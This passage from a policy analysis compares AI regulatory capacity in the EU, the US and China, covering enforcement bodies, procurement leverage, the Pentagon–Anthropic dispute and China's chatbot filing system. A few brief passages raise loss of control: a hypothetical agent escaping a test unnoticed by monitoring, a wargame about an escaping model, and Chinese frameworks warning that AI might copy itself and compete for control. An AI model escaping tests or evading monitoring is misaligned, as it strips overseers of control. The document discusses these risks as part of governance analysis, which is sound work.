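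The EU faces a milder version of this problem. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. The office has since gained help from a 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. But three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing use and test results.

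A list of legal powers is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a regulator can compel. Governments can achieve more through cooperation, and the UK institute has learned a great deal this way.

### Why a regulator might not use its powers

If a regulator never fines anyone, every company may be obeying out of fear, or the regulator may be too weak to act. The lack of fines doesn't show which explanation is right, but other evidence can.

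| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The power deters companies | Developers improve their practices shortly before the power takes effect, and independent tests confirm the improvement |
| Too few staff | Company replies wait months for a review, and evaluations start late or never finish |
| Too little evidence | Outsiders discover most breaches, and officials close cases because they can't prove what happened |
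| No political backing | Staff recommend action and senior officials block it, or cases stop after a foreign government objects |
| A gap in the law | The regulator's lawyers or a court decide that the conduct is outside its powers |

The absence of fines can be weak evidence about whether a regulator deters companies, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an observer thinks a regulator is equally likely to be deterring companies or too weak to act. The chance of a year without a fine is 90 per cent if the regulator deters companies and 95 per cent if it is weak. After such a year, the probability of deterrence falls only from 50 to 49 per cent.

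The observer then learns that several developers fixed security flaws just before the regulator gained its powers. If such fixes were 60 per cent likely under deterrence and 15 per cent likely under weakness, the probability of deterrence rises to 79 per cent. One well-documented change in companies' behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence than a year without fines.

Researchers could look for such changes by comparing what developers did in the EU and the UK before and after 2 August 2026. The comparison would be imperfect, because a company that improves its security for European regulators will often improve it everywhere. The improvement would then appear in the UK too, and the EU's law might seem to have had no effect.

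The Commission sent formal requests within 22 days of gaining its new powers, so it had enough political backing to ask questions. The poor quality of the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first provided suggests that the threat of a fine hadn't made them fully open. The research exemption may explain some of the Commission's caution. Very little can be inferred from the lack of fines after four months, since the Digital Services Act cases took more than a year to lead to any.

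A scenario writer who wants to be sure that the Commission can use its powers could set the value at "by 31 December 2027, the Commission has completed two compulsory evaluations of frontier models, and a developer has obeyed at least one order that it had first resisted". Requiring that the developer first resisted the order excludes changes it was already planning.

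## Enforcement by national authorities in the European Union

The European Commission can question OpenAI about its models, but national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models. The AI Act calls these products AI systems. A hiring tool that ranks job applicants, for example, is an AI system even if a general-purpose model does the ranking.

Each member state must appoint two kinds of authority, known together as national competent authorities. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market. It can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. One market surveillance authority in each country also acts as the single contact point for the public,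 the Commission and other member states.

### Following a complaint

Suppose a job applicant in Munich suspects in March 2028 that a hiring tool gave her a low ranking because of her age. A small Berlin company launched the tool that January, using an American developer's frontier model. Her complaint could go through these steps:

1. **Applicant to national authority:** She complains to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's central complaints body for the AI Act, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.
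2. **National authority to toolmaker:** The agency asks the Berlin company for documentation, data sets and source code, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* allows for. The company replies that the ranking comes from the model and that it doesn't know how the developer trained it.
3. **National authority to EU AI Office:** Under Article 75 of the AI Act, the agency can ask the office for information about the model that it couldn't get itself.
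4. **EU AI Office to developer:** The office obtains the information from the American developer if it doesn't already have it.
5. **EU AI Office to national authority:** The office has 30 days to send the agency whatever it considers relevant.
6. **National authority to toolmaker:** The agency can order the Berlin company to correct the tool, and can fine it.

The agency can't order the developer to change the model, because only the Commission supervises models. The Berlin company might have to switch to another model or stop selling its tool, even if the developer caused the problem.

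The route is different if the American developer itself sells the hiring tool. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the EU AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The Federal Network Agency would have to send the office a reasoned request through Germany's single contact point. The office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act. The applicant could also complain to the office directly.

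German authorities would still supervise the employer that used the tool. One rejected job application could therefore lead to a case in Brussels against the developer and another in Germany against the employer.

### What the Omnibus changed

The hypothetical complaint is set in 2028 because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Omnibus also moved the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

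The Omnibus cites the late appointment of national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards as reasons for the delay. Weak capacity in some countries therefore helped postpone the rules in all of them, including those that had appointed their authorities on time.

A company that first sells a high-risk system before the new start date can keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the Berlin company had launched its tool in November 2027, the applicant might have had no case under the high-risk rules. How long the exemption lasts could depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change.

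National authorities already have other rules to enforce. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. New prohibitions on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The Omnibus also moved some supervision from the member states to the EU AI Office. Besides systems that companies build on their own models, the office now supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and products with their own safety laws, even when one company makes both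 the model and the system.

This adds work for an office that has already had trouble hiring. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. It does let the office recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules.

### How far member states have got

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities and tell the European Commission which one would be the contact point. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The Commission marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It can start infringement proceedings against states that miss the deadline.

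The list of contact points is a poor indicator of capacity, because a state can have working authorities without appearing on it. Denmark's law appointing its authorities had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026, but neither country was listed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's fuller count, nine states had designated both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026, 12 had partly done so or proposed a law, and six had designated neither. Germany's law came into force on 29 July, bringing the number with both to at least ten.

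Even this count can overstate how prepared states are. Ireland is in the first group because it named its authorities through a regulation in 2025. But Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) lists Ireland among the countries whose main implementing laws, covering powers and sanctions, were still proposals in June. Of the 21 states it surveyed, only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force.

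In August 2026, a year after Denmark's law took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country still hadn't appointed a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain. The article was about transparency rules that had just begun to apply, so the earlier law may not have covered them. If so, a coder would need to score Denmark separately for each set of rules.

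Counting states also ignores their size. By a rough calculation from national populations, the nine states counted in June had about a fifth of the EU's people. Germany's law added only one state to the count but raised the share of the population to nearly two-fifths.

### One regulator or many

Cyprus has given every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Germany has concentrated market surveillance in the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and named four notifying authorities. It planned to open a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate them.

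A single regulator makes it easier for people to know where to complain and lets a country put its few AI specialists in one team. In *KI-MIG*, the German testing industry's association, TÜV-Verband, welcomed the concentration of supervision but also called for building up capable authorities quickly.

When a country has 15 regulators, someone has to decide which one handles a hiring tool that also processes health data. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that states are struggling to make regulators cooperate across sectors and borders, and that there is no easy solution. According to Euronews (2025), the Irish government described Ireland as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. It was referring to the appointment of regulators, since Ireland hadn't yet created its coordinating office.

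Comparable public figures for these authorities' staff and budgets are hard to find, so nobody can easily tell whether Ireland's 15 bodies together have more AI experts than Germany's agency. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to report their authorities' resources to the Commission every two years. The next reports are due by August 2027, and publishing them would help anyone trying to score national capacity.

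### What data protection law suggests

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a longer enforcement record. National authorities enforce it and have to cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". The authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on Facebook and Instagram for the whole EU.

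On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, an Austrian and a Belgian complained about the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used personal data for advertising. The Irish authority investigated and sent draft decisions to the other national authorities. Some objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, had to settle the dispute. Ireland announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints. The EU has since adopted new procedural rules for cross-border cases.

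The one-stop shop can make enforcement across the EU depend on the resources of one small country. Suppose a lead authority receives 60 cases a year and can finish 40. After three years it has a backlog of 60 cases, so a new case waits 18 months before the authority starts on it. Doubling the staff of every other authority would barely shorten the wait.

The AI Act has no equivalent rule for independent toolmakers. The Federal Network Agency could investigate a hiring tool sold in Germany even if its maker were in Dublin. This avoids the wait for the Irish authority, but two authorities might reach different conclusions about the same tool, and an applicant in a country without an authority gets little help. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills and found that enforcement is now a greater test for the single market than differences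 between national rules are.

The Omnibus makes the EU AI Office the only authority that can act against the provider in most cases involving products that frontier developers build on their own models. The Office will not depend on the budget of one small country, but it could still develop a backlog of cases.

### The case for local regulators

There are good reasons to keep some enforcement with national authorities. A national regulator can read a job advertisement in Finnish, knows what local employers may ask applicants, and can visit a company without much travel. Finland's market surveillance authorities include its energy, transport and medicines regulators, which already know the industries where many AI systems will operate. An AI specialist might find a medical tool accurate on average but miss that doctors use it on patients it was never intended for.

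The Omnibus partly reflects this argument, since it leaves critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products to national authorities. States have been much better at naming bodies to protect fundamental rights, perhaps because these bodies usually existed already. All 27 had done so by June 2026, and Austria had 19 such bodies even though it had appointed neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority.

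However, these bodies depend partly on the missing authorities. Under the Omnibus, they request an AI system's documents from the market surveillance authority, although they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. A medicines regulator has medical expertise but may have no staff who can test a language model. National authorities can ask the EU's scientific panel for help. They may have to pay for it, but this is probably cheaper than hiring a full team in each country.

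### Separate scores for Brussels and the member states

An exercise that gives "the EU" one score for capacity has to combine an office that is questioning OpenAI with countries that haven't chosen a regulator. An illustrative scale for both could be:

- **0:** no responsible authority
- **1:** some authorities appointed or proposed
- **2:** all required authorities appointed
- **3:** as 2, and the authority has formally demanded information under the AI Act
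- **4:** as 3, and a company has obeyed an order to change or withdraw a product

The national scores below use the June count, updated for Germany.

| Part of the EU | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of models | 3 | The EU AI Office has sent formal requests but announced no orders |
| Median member state | 1 | Ten states score at least 2, 11 score 1 and six score 0 |
| Weakest member state | 0 | Six states had appointed no authority |

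The median score is that of the 14th of the 27 states, so it would rise to 2 if four more states completed their appointments. Some may have done so since June. Poland's lower house, for example, had already passed its law. National authorities discussed their experience of market surveillance at a meeting in November, according to Uuk, so a few of the ten may deserve a 3.

In a wargame about a model that escapes during testing, the facilitator should use the score for model supervision. With the median state's score, the European team would be unable to send even the questions that the Commission has already sent. In a game about biased hiring tools, giving every country a 3 would give Austria and Belgium investigators they do not have. The median suits a scenario about Europe in general, while the weakest score shows what might happen to the people with the least protection. For a scenario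 set in one country, that country's own score is better than either.

For a scenario set after the high-risk rules begin, appointing authorities will no longer be enough. A stricter value might be "on 2 December 2027, every member state has a market surveillance authority, and at least 14 have one that can impose fines and employs at least five people who can test AI systems".

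## Procurement and other leverage without a regulatory statute

European authorities enforce an AI law, but the US federal government has no general law for frontier AI. It influences developers mainly as a customer and through powers that Congress created for other purposes, and officials can also ask developers for voluntary cooperation.

| Lever | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
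| Contract terms | Buy only from companies that accept certain conditions | Covers only what the government buys |
| Exclusion | Stop using a company's products and keep contractors from using them on government work | The government loses the product, and a court may reverse the decision |
| Security clearances | Decide who may work with classified information | Normally covers only government work |
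| Export licences | Decide which foreigners may receive a technology | Doesn't stop foreign competitors |
| Emergency production powers | Make a company put defence orders first | Untested as a way to change an AI model |
| Public pressure | Praise or criticize a company | The company can ignore it |
| Private requests | Ask a company to share, delay or stop something | The company can refuse, and outsiders may never hear about it |

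### From a purchasing memo to a penalty

Suppose a civilian agency wants an AI system to help decide benefit claims. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. **The budget office sets the rules.** In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.
2. **The agency classifies the use.** M-25-21 treats AI that largely determines people's access to benefits as "high-impact". The agency must test such a system in advance, assess its likely effects and monitor it.
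3. **The agency writes the contract.** Under M-25-22, the contract should stop the vendor from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It should also make it easy to switch to another supplier.
4. **Officials check the vendor's work.** They need some technical skill for this, or they have to trust the vendor's own test results.
5. **The agency uses a remedy if the vendor breaks the terms.** It can withhold payment, demand a correction or end the contract. In serious cases, the government can bar the company from federal contracts for a period.

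These conditions apply only to companies that want the sale, and those companies may sell the same model to other customers without meeting them. A condition can still reach other customers if maintaining a separate government version costs more than improving the product for everyone.

The conditions may also have little to do with safety. Under a third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The memorandum implements an executive order under which a vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model. A scenario in which "federal contracts include AI conditions" should therefore specify what they are.

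The April memoranda exempt national security systems. The Defense Department also bought frontier AI in 2025 through prototype agreements, which fall outside most standard procurement rules. The department and the developers therefore had to negotiate many of the terms themselves. One of these negotiations broke down in 2026.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its model Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete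 Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and that on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, which the company refused.

Besides ending the contract, the government then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on unrelated work. In March the department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department more typically uses this label for companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. OpenAI meanwhile struck a new deal with the department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*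 (2026).

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider orders on 26 March. Within days, the government's purchasing agency announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her final order permanently blocks these measures but leaves the department free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

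An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized. The department can therefore keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

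On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. A scenario that starts in December 2026 should treat the outcome as undecided.

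The department had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. A military that relies on software in wartime has to know that the supplier won't disable part of it, and elected officials have a stronger claim than a company to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But neither reason explains why the department also needed the supply-risk label. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

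The threat of exclusion did not get Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions. The threat may work better on the next company, because contractors now know that a court has accepted a refusal to change contract terms as part of a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as such a risk.

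The dispute also shows that not all leverage should count as capacity to make AI safer. The developer wanted limits on how people could use its model, and the government used its purchasing power to try to remove them.

### The dependence ratio

A simple measure of a government's power as a customer is the share of a developer's revenue that it provides:

$$D = \frac{G}{R}$$

*G* is annual revenue from the government and *R* is total annual revenue. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a Defense Department contract with a ceiling of $200 million, or $400 million together. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. The ratio is therefore 0.4 per cent.

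Even this ratio is probably too high for these two contracts. A ceiling is the most the department can spend, and it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it announced that award. Anthropic's agreement was also meant to last two years, so its ceiling averages $100 million a year. But the ratio leaves out sales to other agencies and to defence contractors.

The ratio can also change quickly. In mid-2025 the two companies had combined annualised revenue of roughly $15 billion, so the same ceilings would have been nearly 3 per cent of revenue. If developers keep growing in a scenario, the ratio should fall unless government purchases grow as fast.

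The government can have considerable leverage over a company even when its contracts are a small share of the company's revenue, because the company can lose much more than those contracts. A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion, including $0.2 billion from the Defense Department and $5 billion from companies that also have defence contracts. Losing the department's business costs it 0.4 per cent of its revenue. If a supply chain risk label also leads the contractors to withdraw a fifth of their business, the developer loses another $1 billion, bringing the total loss to 2.4 per cent.

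Investors may react too. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A 1 per cent fall from that level would be $20 billion, 100 times the ceiling of the lost contract. But exclusion need not be so damaging. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk.

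Leverage also depends on how much the government needs the company. The threat to drop Claude was credible partly because a competitor was willing to supply the department. If only one developer had a model good enough for an urgent military task, officials would find it much harder to stop using it. An exercise should therefore record the dependence ratio, the share of other customers who would follow the government, and the number of months the government would need to replace the supplier.

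### Export licences and emergency orders

Export licensing can affect a developer that sells nothing to the government. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export, so licensing rules can determine who works on a model as well as who buys it. Officials could also approve licences faster for companies that cooperate on something else, and this bargain might be undetectable from the licence itself.

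Export controls work less well on knowledge that people can rediscover elsewhere. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and failed, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president emergency production powers, including the power to make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. In 2023, the Biden administration also used the Act's information-gathering powers to require companies to report large training runs.

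Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February 2026 that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove Claude's restrictions. He added that this contradicted the threat to call Claude a supply chain risk, since one threat treated the model as essential and the other as dangerous. No court has decided whether the Act lets a president order a developer to change a model, which is different from ordering it to sell one. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a scenario that relies on them should state that they are in force.

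### The White House accord

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 relies on public commitment. It calls for four layers of control at each company, according to Mascellino:

1. Staff monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
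3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring missed an agent that had escaped from a test. The auditor tells the board committee, which should insist on a repair. None of the four layers includes a government official, so the Commerce Department might never hear about it.

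Little is known about how anyone will monitor the accord. Trump called it morally binding and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He later chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Task Force, but it is unclear whether the task force will see the audits. A scenario writer can assume that the accord has six signatories as of December 2026, but not that each has a working audit system.

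The accord could still matter. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and according to its text, lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law. A developer might also copy the promises into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, which would make them enforceable in California.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. In the autumn of 2026, it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The request came after researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography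 Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), published in early December, weeks after the request, summarizes the New York Times report.

The companies' joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also defended testing models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

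The request may have worked. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused this research, with Anthropic in a "holding pattern" since October. But the companies may instead have protected their findings and otherwise carried on. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether every company had paused.

At least a partial pause seems more likely. The joint statement doesn't deny one, and the companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, so their silence is only weak evidence against a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that such decisions rightly belong to the government. Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing what each new model could do.

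If the pause happened, the agency privately persuaded several competitors to stop sensitive work within weeks, apparently without a new law or the threat of a fine. That would show that private requests can work much faster than legislation. Meanwhile, officials could prepare their public warning of 2 December, which urged organizations to move to newer encryption.

But the speed had drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. By some estimates Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, so the delay could erase about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, who said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," expects foreign companies to do the research anyway.

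The NSA is also considering firmer rules. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Clearance requirements rarely apply to theoretical science, and this one could shut out many of the companies' foreign experts. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A first look would help the agency warn potential victims, but because the agency also breaks codes, it might prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. Reuters couldn't determine whether these rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

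### Scoring leverage that leaves few records

VandeHei likens the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If the report is accurate, the United States has more capacity to change what developers do than its laws and the US centre's budget suggest. But the public doesn't know which models these were, what the testers found, or whether safety was the reason for the administration's decisions.

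Requests that companies refuse are probably more likely to become public than those they accept. Suppose officials make 25 private requests, and companies accept 20 and refuse five. If two of the accepted requests and four of the refused ones become public, outsiders would calculate a success rate of 33 per cent, although the true rate is 80 per cent.

Giving each company a single score for obedience would also be misleading. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demand despite the threat of exclusion, yet it reportedly accepted the NSA's request a few months later. It had sought limits on military uses, but it already shared the NSA's concern about attacks on encryption. Companies may go along with requests they largely agree with, so their compliance in those cases is poor evidence of what officials could achieve against a company's wishes.

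A scenario writer could therefore record who made each request, what they wanted, whether the company had already planned to do it, and how strong the evidence is. A court record would be stronger evidence than a statement by one side, and a statement would be stronger than an anonymous source. A usable value might be "by 31 December 2028, at least two frontier developers have each delayed a planned release by 30 days or more because a federal agency raised a safety concern, and both the agency and the developer have confirmed it".

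## China's capacity to regulate AI compared with Western governments'

The US government influences AI developers largely through contracts and private requests, while China requires companies to submit many AI services for an official check before launch. In December 2026, no Western government had an equivalent check for AI models in general. It is much less clear how much Chinese officials learn from the check about a model's most dangerous abilities.

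### Rules and agencies

China has no general AI law. Its rules cover particular kinds of product, and the government has added to them as new products appeared.

| Since | Covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File the algorithm with the regulator |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", such as face-swapping | Verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Assess safety and file before launch, if the service could influence public opinion |
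| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| July 2026 | Human-like services, such as AI companions | Manage safety from launch to shutdown, and keep users' conversations from third parties |
| November 2026 | Devices with a preinstalled AI agent | Pass tests before connecting to telecoms networks |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on most of these rules, and its provincial offices handle companies' applications. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with industrial policy and devices, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the Ministry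 of Public Security polices networks. A standards committee called TC260 writes many of the technical requirements.

The CAC and four other departments announced the rules on human-like services in April, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on agents. The three agencies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

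Under MIIT's November rules for devices, if a device with a preinstalled agent changes significantly, the manufacturer must notify the ministry and have the device retested (每日经济新闻, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026). Experts must also assess plans for online upgrades before users receive the upgrades (周, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026).

China is likely to add more rules. A new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of AI agents, according to 赵's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026). 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the NDRC said in July it was speeding up work on an AI law, but a scenario set in December 2026 shouldn't count that law among the government's powers.

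### How a chatbot gets through filing

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to launch a chatbot built on its own new model. The process goes roughly like this:

1. **The company tests the model.** It follows a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). This calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the chatbot can't pass by avoiding those subjects.
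2. **The company applies to Beijing's cyberspace office.** It submits its safety assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It files its algorithm separately with the national regulator, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
3. **Officials review the application.** They can put their own questions to the chatbot and ask the company to make changes.
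4. **The national CAC completes the filing.** It publishes the service's name and filing number, which the company must display.

A company that builds an app on a model another company has already filed only has to register the app with a local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Beijing's office guides applicants one-on-one and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

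This procedure works like a licence, although its Chinese name means putting something on record. If officials withhold the filing number, the company can't lawfully offer the chatbot to the public. Nobody outside the government knows how often this happens, because the CAC's announcements list only the services that received a number. The announcements also leave out which questions officials asked and whether they tested a version without safeguards.

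The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months without filing it. A similar gap in the EU's AI Act may protect OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the number of filings shows

The CAC had 64 generative AI services on file by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

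The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) filed about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. The increase could mean that officials are working faster, checking less or receiving more applications for simple products.

The same announcement lists a change to only one existing service's record in September and October. Developers must have updated far more models than that, so most updates probably don't lead to a new official review. Under the national standard, though, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessments after important updates.

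### Controlling content and assessing catastrophic risk

The standard's 31 risks include inciting subversion, harming the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The list does not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, though officials could perhaps fit some dangerous answers under "endangering national security". Political requirements have also become part of China's technical standards for generative AI, according to research described in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

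A 90 per cent pass mark makes some sense for content, because a chatbot gives millions of answers and one rude reply does little harm, but it would be a poor way to detect a catastrophic ability. Suppose a company added 20 questions about biological weapons to a 2,000-question test. If its model gave dangerous help on all 20 but acceptable answers to 95 per cent of the rest, the model would score 94 per cent and pass.

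The two kinds of test also need different skills. Officials can run a content test with a list of questions and some trained readers, but testing whether a model could break into a hospital's network takes specialists like those who build the UK institute's simulated networks.

In early 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tested AI agents that run on devices. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, early results showed that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks.

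Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously in their documents. TC260 wrote in a 2024 framework, published under the CAC's guidance, that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control, and it added a principle of preventing loss of control in the 2025 version. A third version followed in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China. But these frameworks are guidance, and a developer can file a chatbot without showing that it has tested for such risks.

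Chinese officials can block a chatbot over its politics, and they could use the same power to block one that helps terrorists make a virus. They would first have to discover that the chatbot was capable of giving such help.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the body that China presents as its safety institute. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions, and it doesn't test models itself. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found the association's leaders' claims of government support credible, but couldn't establish its exact relationship with the government (*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*).

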